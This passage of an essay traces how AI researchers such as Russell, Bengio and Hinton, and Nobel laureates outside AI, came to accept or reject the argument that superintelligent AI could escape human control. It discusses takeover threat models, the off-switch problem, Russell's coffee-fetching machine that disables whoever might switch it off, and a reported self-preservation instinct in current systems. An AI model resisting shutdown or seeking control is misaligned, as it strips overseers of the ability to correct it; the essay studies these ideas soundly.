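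He seems to have come up with the question of what happens if AI succeeds on his own, and he published it five years before MIRI existed. He also read a lot of science fiction as a child, as he told de Quetteville in *Will AI rule the world?*, so the idea of dangerous machines was hardly new to him. But someone can ask what happens if AI succeeds without having a reason to expect disaster.

The third edition, published in 2009, included the reasons. Russell and Norvig gave most of the risks of AI a paragraph or two each, but gave three and a half pages to the possibility that success might end the human race. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) includes long extracts. The textbook covers Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, Omohundro's warning that even a chess program could endanger society, and Yudkowsky's work on Friendly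 AI. It also has an unattributed example. If engineers tell a machine to minimise human suffering over time, its best plan is to kill everybody quickly, because people will find a way to suffer even in paradise. This example explains the fourth step in two sentences, and it may well be Russell and Norvig's own.

Russell had the argument in his own textbook about four years before he fully accepted it. He recalls that around 2010, the people worried about AI risk were mostly outside mainstream AI. By 2013 he had decided that the risk was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and that November he tried the idea out on an audience of mostly retired people at a London art gallery. In an essay for the website Edge, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he credits Omohundro, Bostrom "and others" with explaining why capable machines with the wrong values could threaten the human species.

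However, Russell did more than copy what he read. In the comments on the LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, one reader questioned the textbook's summary of Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig present the challenge as one of "mechanism design" under a system of checks and balances. Those terms suggest several agents restraining one another, and the reader was fairly sure that Yudkowsky did not see the problem that way. Either Russell and Norvig had misunderstood him, or they disagreed without saying so. If they disagreed, Russell was already thinking the problem through for himself.

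Russell's clearest original contribution is a proposed solution. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro when he reflected that the purpose of AI must be to improve human experience, and that a machine does not know what good human experience is. According to de Quetteville, this led him to want machines that pursue people's objectives and remain unsure what those are, whereas engineers had judged machines by how well they achieve the objectives they are given.

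A small calculation shows why uncertainty might help with the shutdown problem. Suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Acting at once is worth zero on average, and dropping the plan is also worth zero. If the machine waits and lets the owner block a bad plan, the result is worth 10 half the time and zero the other half, for an average of 5. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears once the machine is certain about the plan, and it weakens if the owner is a poor judge of plans.

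Russell now gives all five steps, though he often leaves some out. His statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell* page goes directly from superhuman intelligence to the problem of keeping power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. That is close to Butler's argument of 1863, and an optimist could reply that powerful machines might be friendly. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he gave the middle part of the argument, saying that the trouble comes from "a combination of misalignment and competence", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He tends to cite other people's estimates of probability. In New Delhi he mentioned company estimates of 10 to 20 per cent and engineers who had told him 60 or 70.

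He seems "partly independent", since he found the question alone but read much of the answer in other people's work. Others have since learned the case for AI risk from him. One is Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on probability and causation. Pearl says on the cover of *Human Compatible* that the book made him "a convert".

### The founders of DeepMind

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. When Google bought it in 2014, one of their conditions was that Google set up an AI ethics board. Legg had ended his 2008 doctoral dissertation by observing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 Q&A for LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of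 human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg counts as someone who got the case for AI risk from others, because he had plenty of exposure to it. He has said that reading Kurzweil around 2001 convinced him that human-level AI could arrive in the 2020s. His doctoral supervisor was Hutter, whose lecture slide credited Good, Moravec and Vinge. In 2006, two years before his dissertation, Legg disputed on his blog the hope that anyone could prove an AI to be Friendly, so he knew Yudkowsky's version of the case well enough to argue with it.

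He and Hutter did contribute to the second step by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition doesn't restrict which goals a machine has, so anyone who accepts it has given up the idea that intelligence brings good aims with it. People who think real intelligence includes wisdom will reject the definition, so the disagreement remains but shifts to what intelligence means.

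It is harder to tell whether Hassabis reached the argument on his own. He was a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he became a neuroscientist, and he met Legg at University College London shortly before they started the company. Both men spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, MIRI's conference, where they met Peter Thiel, an early funder of both organisations. Hassabis must have heard the argument by then, but he might easily have had the same thought years earlier, so his entry is "unclear". He says the probability of catastrophe is not zero. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, he and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, each said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop. These statements are good evidence of how seriously he takes the danger, but they don't show where he got the idea.

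### Krueger and Bengio

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, went into AI largely because he already feared that it could cause human extinction. As far as he knows, only one person did so before him. When he was at college in 2007, a fan of Kurzweil persuaded him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in history. His own additional worry was that competition might drive people to replace themselves with machines piece by piece, just as it leads them to keep producing climate change and the threat of nuclear war, which nobody wants. He knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were making similar arguments, and he thought the arguments were pretty good. But he was never quite convinced that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over. He thought it more likely that somebody would recklessly or negligently build one that did.

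In 2012 Krueger watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and stopped thinking that human-level AI was a century away. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he then went to Montreal hoping to learn that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". Once, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

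Krueger also reached the case for AI risk partly on his own. He had already heard the conclusion, but he built his argument about competition himself, much as Cade had in 1966.

One of Krueger's supervisors in Montreal was Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject newspaper coverage, Bengio attributed the interest to people reading too much science fiction. In person, he pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. He and Krueger also argued about the subject on the research group's mailing list, in a thread with 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

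By 2019 Bengio was more sympathetic. His endorsement on the cover of Russell's book describes machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend" as a fundamental challenge for humanity. That autumn, when Russell and LeCun argued on Facebook about whether a machine would resist being switched off, Bengio joined in to ask LeCun for his answer to Russell's point. So he had encountered the third and fourth steps, in Russell's words, more than three years before he changed his public position.

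Yoshua Bengio changed his view in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, the software designer Andy Matuschak quotes him from that April. Bengio said he had signed a letter calling for a pause because of "an unexpected acceleration", and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. In May he published an essay called *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He begins with two hypotheses: that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is itself a machine, and that a computer with human learning ability would surpass us because of advantages such as speed and memory. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. He argues that such a machine could go rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity, and that nobody yet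 knows how to guarantee that they do. He also expects such systems to acquire the goal of preserving themselves. His essay therefore contains all five steps of the case for AI risk. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he also compares the machines to a new species and points out that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, mostly by accident.

In August 2023 Bengio wrote a second essay, about the psychology of changing his mind. He wrote that it is painful for researchers to think their own work may contribute to something so destructive, and that human nature inclines them to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In later interviews he has talked about his grandson, and about realising that the boy might not have a life in twenty years' time. Merton's work suggests why these accounts are credible, since they do nothing for Bengio's reputation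 as an original thinker. He says he had met the argument and kept it at a distance, not that he discovered it. It reached him from other people, and he was slow to accept it. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent, in a remark that the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes.

### Hinton and Hofstadter

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 got more attention than anyone else's, partly because he left Google to speak freely. But he had been pessimistic about AI for years. Raffi Khatchadourian, who profiled Bostrom for the *New Yorker* in 2015, heard Hinton and Bostrom talk at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and he admitted that he kept doing the research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control such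 a machine, Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

So in 2015 he already accepted the first step for the distant future and doubted that people would stay in control. In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so.

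Hinton's reason was technical and largely his own. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains because he assumed brains learn better. Then he noticed that the largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections, against about a hundred trillion in a human brain, but knew far more than any one person. Identical digital copies can also share what they learn by averaging the changes to their connections. If a thousand copies each read a different book, every copy can learn from all thousand, whereas a thousand people would have to explain the books to one another. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind.

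His argument for the third step, that machines will seek control, is much the same as the one Omohundro and Bostrom had already made. In 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within about thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. He counts as partly independent, because his support for the first step is new and he may have reached his pessimism about control by himself. But he had talked to Bostrom about it by 2015.

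Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), spent most of his career doubting that machines would soon rival the human mind. In a 2023 interview, which Matuschak quotes, he called the prospect "terrifying" and said he thought about it practically every day. He described watching machines reach one goal after another that he had considered out of reach, starting with chess and continuing through Go and translation to language models. He felt that his beliefs were collapsing and that machines would soon far surpass humanity.

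Hofstadter had known the idea for a long time. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100, with Kurzweil and Moravec among the speakers. In 2006 he spoke at the first Singularity Summit, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky were also on the programme. His former student Melanie Mitchell reports that he was already telling Google engineers in 2014 how much these scenarios frightened him, although he was still sceptical about them. Hofstadter fears that machines will eclipse humanity. He says little about what goals they will have or why they would resist control, so even now he gives only the first step of the argument and part of the last. Transmission fits his case best, though he never adopted the whole argument.

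| Person | First known statement of the worry | Earlier exposure | Steps given | Stated probability | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1995 as a question, 2013 as a conviction | Good, Minsky, Omohundro, Yudkowsky | 1–5 | None of his own | Partly independent |
| Legg | 2008 | Kurzweil, Hutter, Yudkowsky | 1, 5; 2 and 4 implied | 5–50% (2011) | Transmitted |
| Hassabis | By 2014 | Legg, Singularity Summit | 1, 5 | Above zero | Unclear |
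| Krueger | By 2013 | Kurzweil's ideas, online writers | 1, 4, 5; 3 with doubts | – | Partly independent |
| Hinton | 2015 | Bostrom, by 2015 | 1, 3, 4, 5; 2 implied | 10–20% (2024) | Partly independent |
| Bengio | 2023 | Krueger, Bostrom, Russell | 1–5 | About 20% (2023) | Transmitted |
| Hofstadter | 2014 | Kurzweil, Moravec, Singularity Summit | 1; 5 in part | – | Transmitted |

### Persuaded by an argument or by a machine

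Arguments persuaded Russell before any system looked remotely dangerous, and Legg when most of his colleagues thought human-level AI was a fantasy. Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter had known the arguments for years, but became convinced when they saw what the machines could do. Krueger needed both, since he was already afraid and the 2012 lectures made that fear urgent.

The evidence that moved the second group bore almost entirely on the first step, whether superintelligence will arrive soon, so responding to it doesn't by itself make them better witnesses. A hypothetical scientist in 2019 might see a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it comes. The overall risk is 2 per cent, which the scientist considers low enough to leave to others. After trying GPT-4 in 2023, the scientist raises the first number to 80 per cent. The overall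 risk rises eightfold to 16 per cent, although the scientist has done no new thinking about goals, shutdown or control. An estimate like the 20 per cent has a different source, and in Bengio's case, at least, we know roughly what it was.

Someone who was persuaded by seeing a capable system, but already knew the rest of the argument, therefore didn't derive it on their own. They may have derived one premise, as Hinton did when he came up with his own explanation of why digital learners might overtake us. These changes of mind are still evidence for the argument, because it reflects badly on Bengio's and Hinton's life's work and both had a strong motive to find a flaw in it. Bengio wrote a long essay in 2024 going through the objections one by one, and found none of them convincing.

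The behaviour of AI systems might also provide evidence for the later steps. According to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell said in November 2026 that observation, and to some extent measurement, shows that today's systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct. A researcher who had never met the argument could in principle see such behaviour in a test and work out the third step from it. But hardly anyone in AI can now be new to the argument, which has been in the standard textbook since 2009 and in films for far longer. The systems' behaviour may not be independent evidence either, because they learn from human writing, which includes decades of stories about computers that refuse to be switched off and many papers predicting that they will.

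If the newer converts believed in the danger only because they saw AI progressing, a disappointing spell should have weakened their belief. This was roughly tested in 2025, when a run of setbacks led many people to decide that the danger had been exaggerated. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio, and reports that they were still deeply committed. This is only mild evidence that their belief rests on more than recent progress, because public advocates rarely recant after one bad year.

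### LeCun and other dissenters

Many people who know the field just as well looked at the same systems and were not alarmed. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called talk of existential risk "premature", "preposterous" and "complete B.S.", and says that superintelligent machines will be under our control. Nielsen compares these remarks with Hinton's and Bengio's, and thinks the two sides sincerely start from different assumptions. He rejects the usual explanation, that each side is protecting its income or fame, because the sceptics don't want to die and many of the worried have given up fortunes to work on safety.

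LeCun agrees that machines will one day surpass people at everything, but he denies that this makes them dangerous. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution, which machines have not gone through, rather than from intelligence. They were using orthogonality, the idea that intelligence brings no particular goals with it, to reassure readers that it brings no desire for power either.

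In the Facebook argument that Bengio joined, Russell answered with a simple example of the third step. A machine whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, if it can, even without a survival instinct. LeCun replied that one would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they went, as they do with other machines.

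I think Russell was right on the narrow point that a machine without safeguards would have a reason to resist, and LeCun concedes this in his reply. They still disagree about the fourth step, whether engineers can write safeguards that work. LeCun has a serious case there, because engineers made jet engines extremely reliable without first proving a theorem about them, by building many engines and studying the failures. The analogy holds only while failures are small enough to study, so it fails if an early mistake produces a machine that can prevent its own correction.

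LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong road to human-level intelligence, because they do not learn how the physical world works. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a new company, AMI Labs. In 2026 it was still working on systems meant to predict the consequences of actions and choose the actions that best meet an objective, with guardrails built into the objective. It is odd for him to dismiss the risk argument while building these, since a machine that plans toward an objective is much closer to Russell's coffee-fetcher than a chatbot is. Language models have also gone further than he expected. In November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used its model Claude to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which prompted NDTV to interview Russell. Mathematics requires reasoning, though LeCun can fairly say that it is not the physical world.

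Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, objects to the second step instead. In 2019 she argued in the *New York Times* that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also have the common sense to know that people didn't want it to solve climate change by killing them. The standard answer is that a machine, like the paperclip maker, can know what people want without sharing their aims. Her objection is stronger against systems that learn their behaviour from human language, since they might learn people's aims as well as what those aims are.

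Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, has a simpler objection. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers a week after the extinction statement of 2023, he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but still struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He had earlier compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He is asking for a mechanism, which the five steps don't provide, more than rejecting a particular step. Russell answered in September 2026 that chimpanzees could not have described how humans might wipe them out, because they have no conception of a nuclear weapon, as reported in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. That explains why nobody can supply the details, but it won't persuade someone like Ng, who wants to see them before accepting the risk.

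## What have Nobel laureates outside AI concluded, and how did they get there?

AI researchers may have heard the risk argument from colleagues, at conferences or in their field's standard textbook, so it is hard to establish that they reached it independently. Laureates in other fields have less contact with that literature, and they have shown that they can reach important results before others do. (Hinton and Hassabis are also Nobel laureates, but they work in AI.) Quite a few laureates have called AI dangerous, but most did so by signing statements that others wrote, and only a handful have given their own reasons.

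### Wilczek and Hopfield

Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 physics prize for work on the force that binds quarks together, warned about superintelligence earlier than most laureates. In April 2014 he published an article in the *Huffington Post* with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, which the film *Transcendence* had prompted them to write. They argued that no law of physics prevents an arrangement of matter that computes better than a human brain. Creating such a machine, they wrote, might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, and they thought the long-run question was whether anyone could control it at all.

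The four authors credited Good with the idea of machines that keep improving their own design and Vinge with the word "singularity", and they named MIRI among the few institutes working seriously on the problem. Russell had made up his mind the year before, and Tegmark was then setting up the Future of Life Institute. We can't tell from a joint article who contributed which idea, but Wilczek had clearly met the argument by the time he signed it.

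Nine months later, in an essay for Edge, Wilczek gave a reason that may have been his own. He started from the hypothesis that mind is a product of matter. If so, natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. He then drew on the philosopher David Hume, who held in the 1730s that reason serves the passions and does not choose them. A machine's behaviour would therefore depend on the incentives its makers gave it, however well it could reason. This is the second step of the risk argument. Military AI alarmed him most. Its makers would want it to be alert to threats and good at fighting them, and if they got those values even slightly wrong, the result could be paranoia and aggression.

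Other writers on AI have noticed the connection with Hume, so Wilczek may have learned of it from them. Even if he didn't, he wrote the essay after the joint article, so at most he found his own support for part of an argument whose conclusion he already knew.

John Hopfield is only partly an outsider. He is a physicist, but his 1982 model of memory became one of the foundations of neural networks, and he shared the 2024 physics prize with Hinton for it. On the day of the announcement, he told reporters that modern AI unnerved him because nobody understands it well enough to know its limits. He reasoned from physics that when many simple parts interact, the whole can have properties nobody could have predicted from the parts, and an unwanted one may be hidden among them. He compared the danger to ice-nine, which a scientist in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* invents to harden mud for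 soldiers and which ends up freezing the oceans.

This supports the fourth step, since engineers can hardly be confident of a system's goals if they cannot predict its basic properties. But many useful things, including most drugs, have effects that nobody could have predicted from their parts, and we make them safe by testing. To complete the argument, Hopfield would need something like the third step to explain why testing might fail on a very capable machine, and he did not supply it. He had also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. So he knew the conclusion at least eighteen months before he gave his reason for it. But that reason grew out of work he had done forty years earlier, so it seems fair to call his view partly independent.

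### Bernanke and Levitt

Ben Bernanke encountered the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and shared the 2022 economics prize for research on banks. He endorsed the book as a clear and compelling account of the existential risks that highly advanced AI could pose. Saying that AI could pose these risks is weaker than MIRI's conclusion, which the book's title states. Publishers also ask for endorsements, and endorsers aren't expected to check each premise. Bernanke's endorsement shows that an able reader with no stake in the field found the case worth recommending.

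Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who shared the 2013 chemistry prize for computer models of complex molecules, seems to have been an optimist until somebody put the argument to him. In December 2025 he appeared on *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, tries to persuade guests that superintelligence could soon cause human extinction. According to the description of the episode, *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (2025), Levitt arrived optimistic, admitted that he hadn't thought of Shapira's counterarguments before, and changed his beliefs during the conversation.

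That is the host's account, and he is not neutral, as the capitalized "SWAYED" in the title shows. Shapira's description doesn't say which counterarguments were new to Levitt, what probability he gave, or how far he moved. The segment labelled as the argument for doom lasts less than two minutes of an hour-long programme, followed by about nine minutes on optimism, pessimism and other existential risks. In that time, Levitt could have granted that a point was new and serious without accepting all five steps.

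Levitt was already familiar with the general subject. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *The AI Prescription* describes two sessions in June 2023 on the potential and dangers of AI, including the "existential questions" that ChatGPT had raised. Levitt spoke at the first, and began by comparing biological, human and machine intelligence. If Shapira's account is right, a scientist who had worked with computers for half a century and had lectured on machine intelligence had still not come across the main reasons for alarm or worked them out himself. One case proves little, but this one is direct evidence that a clever person can think about AI without arriving at the argument.

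By July 2026 Levitt was, if anything, more enthusiastic about the technology. He told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that the past year had "completely blown away" his expectations and that Anthropic's Claude Code was now equivalent to a colleague. He predicted that all experiments would run automatically within ten years. His one concern was that senior scientists might stop training junior ones. Whatever he conceded to Shapira had not turned him against AI, but Grove was asking about research, not extinction, so the interview doesn't show that he had changed his mind back.

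Grove's other interviews are similar. Craig Mello, who won the 2006 medicine prize, thinks AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people, which is much of the first step. He also joked that he wanted it implanted in his brain. Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, does not expect machines to surpass human creativity and judgement any time soon. They disagree about how far AI will go, but neither discusses what goals such machines would have.

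### Acemoglu and Penrose

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 laureate, has signed three joint statements about AI since September 2025, but his own writing is mostly sceptical of the case for AI risk. In a 2021 article for the *Washington Post*, he argued that people worry too much about a distant superintelligence and too little about what AI is already doing to jobs, privacy and democracy.

He has also doubted that AI will transform the economy soon. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks that make up a little under 5 per cent of the economy, and would cut the cost of those tasks by about a seventh. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly two-thirds of 1 per cent over the decade. Someone who believes this has little reason, for now, to fear machines that outdo people at everything.

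Acemoglu's arithmetic is fine, but his inputs came from studies of what the models of 2023 could do, and he set aside major scientific discoveries as unlikely to matter within ten years. That assumption now looks like the weakest part of his estimate. Yaghi told the Lindau meeting in 2026 that a type of crystal that used to take a team three to ten years now takes a few weeks with ChatGPT's help. This is evidence from one laboratory, not the whole economy, and Acemoglu could still be right about productivity. But he disputes how soon the first step of the risk argument will come true, so the argument could be sound even if he is right about the next ten years.

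Roger Penrose, who shared the 2020 physics prize for work on black holes, rejects the first step. He gave his reasons in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), long before most people had heard of the debate. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a true statement about numbers that the rules can't prove. Penrose then supposes that some set of rules captures everything a mathematician can come to know. The mathematician could examine the rules, construct the statement for them, and see that it is true. Since the rules can't prove that statement, they don't capture everything the mathematician can know. Penrose concluded that human understanding is not computation, and that no computer, however fast, will have it. He suspects that understanding depends on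 consciousness, and consciousness on physics that we don't yet know.

Most logicians think the argument fails where the mathematician "sees" that the statement is true. The statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for rules complicated enough to describe a human mind, so we might be machines that follow such rules and be unable to tell.

The second problem matters more for AI risk. The first step is about what machines can do, and a machine could surpass people at nearly every mental task without understanding any of them in Penrose's sense. Wiener's 1960 warning required only a machine that was fast and literal, so someone could accept Penrose's whole theory and still fear one. Recent results in mathematics, the field from which Penrose drew his argument, also suggest that if machines have a limit, it is too high to offer much protection. *Royal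 Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, in Times Higher Education, reports that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous problems chosen at the turn of the millennium. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that any given set of rules will leave some truths unproved.

That result also shows how scientists outside AI now tend to become worried. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president, the medicine laureate Paul Nurse, asking him to treat AI as an emergency. They argued from their own expertise that the systems had reached the level of top human mathematicians. For the danger of extinction, they relied on warnings from former employees of AI companies, which they said should not be dismissed as hype.

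### What the signers agreed to

Most of the laureates' signatures appear on five joint statements issued between 2023 and 2026. Some of these statements come much closer than others to making the argument for AI risk.

The shortest of these documents is the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single sentence calls for making this risk "a global priority". Hinton and Hassabis both signed it more than a year before they won their Nobel prizes. It is harder to say how many laureates outside AI signed.

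The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and a research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. Signers urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. The dangers they list include engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and, last, the loss of human control.

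In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers counted ten Nobel laureates. Nine people on the list hold a prize in their own name:

- Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield and Giorgio Parisi (physics)
- Jennifer Doudna (chemistry)
- Daron Acemoglu, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz (economics)
- Maria Ressa and Juan Manuel Santos (peace)

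The tenth is probably Ahmet Üzümcü, who received the 2013 peace prize on behalf of the chemical weapons organisation he led. The campaign now advertises 15 Nobel and Turing laureates, but the total reaches 15 only if it includes three Turing Award winners, Üzümcü, and two scientists who served on the UN's climate panel when it won the peace prize.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, released a stronger text. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names five laureates among the first signers: Hinton, Acemoglu, Wilczek, the astrophysicist John Mather and Beatrice Fihn. Four of them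 won the prize personally, while Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won it. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, soon put the number of laureates at eight.

The statement signed by the most laureates has the least to do with extinction. Sixteen laureates were among the first signers of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised that July. They included Acemoglu, Bernanke, Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. The signers agreed that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution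 did. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reprints their call for research and institutions that would steer AI toward complementing people. None of this concerns machines with goals of their own. The statement is still quite a step from Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by two-thirds of 1 per cent, although he can hold both positions because it says only that AI "may" become so powerful.

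Three days later, a gathering of laureates in Rome adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Vatican hosted the meeting, which a physicians' group against nuclear war and a standing assembly of laureates had initiated, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that 30 laureates and prize-winning organisations were among more than 200 participants, and Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reports that over a dozen laureates signed. The signatories include Santos and Denis Mukwege, both peace laureates, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), and David Gross, who shared Wilczek's physics prize, according to OSV News' *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a clarion call*.

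Much of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is about disarmament and keeping AI out of decisions to launch weapons. But it also calls for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" and opposes "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless people can monitor and stop it. This self-improvement is the intelligence explosion Good described in 1965, and the condition is a version of his proviso about control.

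### Signatures and discoveries

These signatures don't show that any signer reached the case for AI risk independently. An organiser drafts a text, keeps it short so that people with different reasons can accept it, and sends it round. Acemoglu could sign the call to prohibit superintelligence because he has long wanted companies to build tools that help workers instead of machines that replace them. Ressa, a journalist, presented the red lines call at the United Nations, but in her published comment she worried about disinformation, pandemics and human rights, not about machines escaping control. Signers of that call attribute its key claim to others, writing that "many experts" warn it will become increasingly difficult to keep meaningful human control.

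The laureates in Rome heard the case for AI risk from specialists at the meeting itself. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, and that participants heard expert presentations on frontier AI before they issued the declaration. Brian Schmidt, a 2011 physics laureate, said afterwards that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk". He may well be right, but if participants needed the conference to clarify the risk, they had not already worked it out on their own.

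The totals also overlap. Hinton signed in May 2023, September 2025 and October 2025, Acemoglu appears on three of the lists, and Stiglitz and Santos each signed two of the five statements. Two of the organising bodies belong to Russell and Tegmark, who wrote the 2014 article with Wilczek, so the invitations were not independent of one another. Organisers also don't publish the names of laureates who declined. Still, the signatures show that a good many distinguished people consider the danger respectable enough to attach their names to, which would have been hard to imagine in 2012.

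There is no clear example among these people of a laureate outside AI who worked out the case for AI risk independently. The search covered the joint statements and some well-known writings and remarks, but not every laureate's lectures, letters and memoirs, which could easily contain an earlier example. The table gives the date of each earliest known public statement, which may not be the first.

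| Name | Field of prize | First public statement | Known earlier exposure | Steps stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilczek | Physics | 2014 | Good, Vinge, Russell, Tegmark | 1, 2, 5; 4 in part |
| Hopfield | Physics | 2023 as a signer, 2024 with reasons | The 2023 pause letter | 4; 1 and 5 in part |
| Bernanke | Economics | 2025 | MIRI's book | None of his own |
| Levitt | Chemistry | 2023 on AI, 2025 on extinction | Possibly the 2023 Lindau sessions | None known |
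| Acemoglu | Economics | 2021 | The public debate on superintelligence | Doubts 1 for the near future |
| Penrose | Physics | 1989 | Claims by AI researchers that machines can think | Rejects 1 |

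## Why would able scientists not derive it unaided?

Most able scientists, like Levitt, seem never to have worked out the main reasons for alarm themselves. People have offered at least seven explanations. Four are that superintelligence seemed too far off to study, that it belonged to no discipline, that the argument came without data, and that worrying about it was bad for careers and peace of mind. Three more are that some people saw what was coming and welcomed it, that the necessary way of thinking is rare, and that the argument is wrong.

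Most of these explanations began as accounts of why experts dismiss the argument after hearing it. This section has to explain why so few people thought of it in the first place, which is a slightly different question.

### Too far away

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, collected some of the best evidence on how far off AI researchers thought superintelligence was, although he meant to show something else. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who have long records of significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more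 than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

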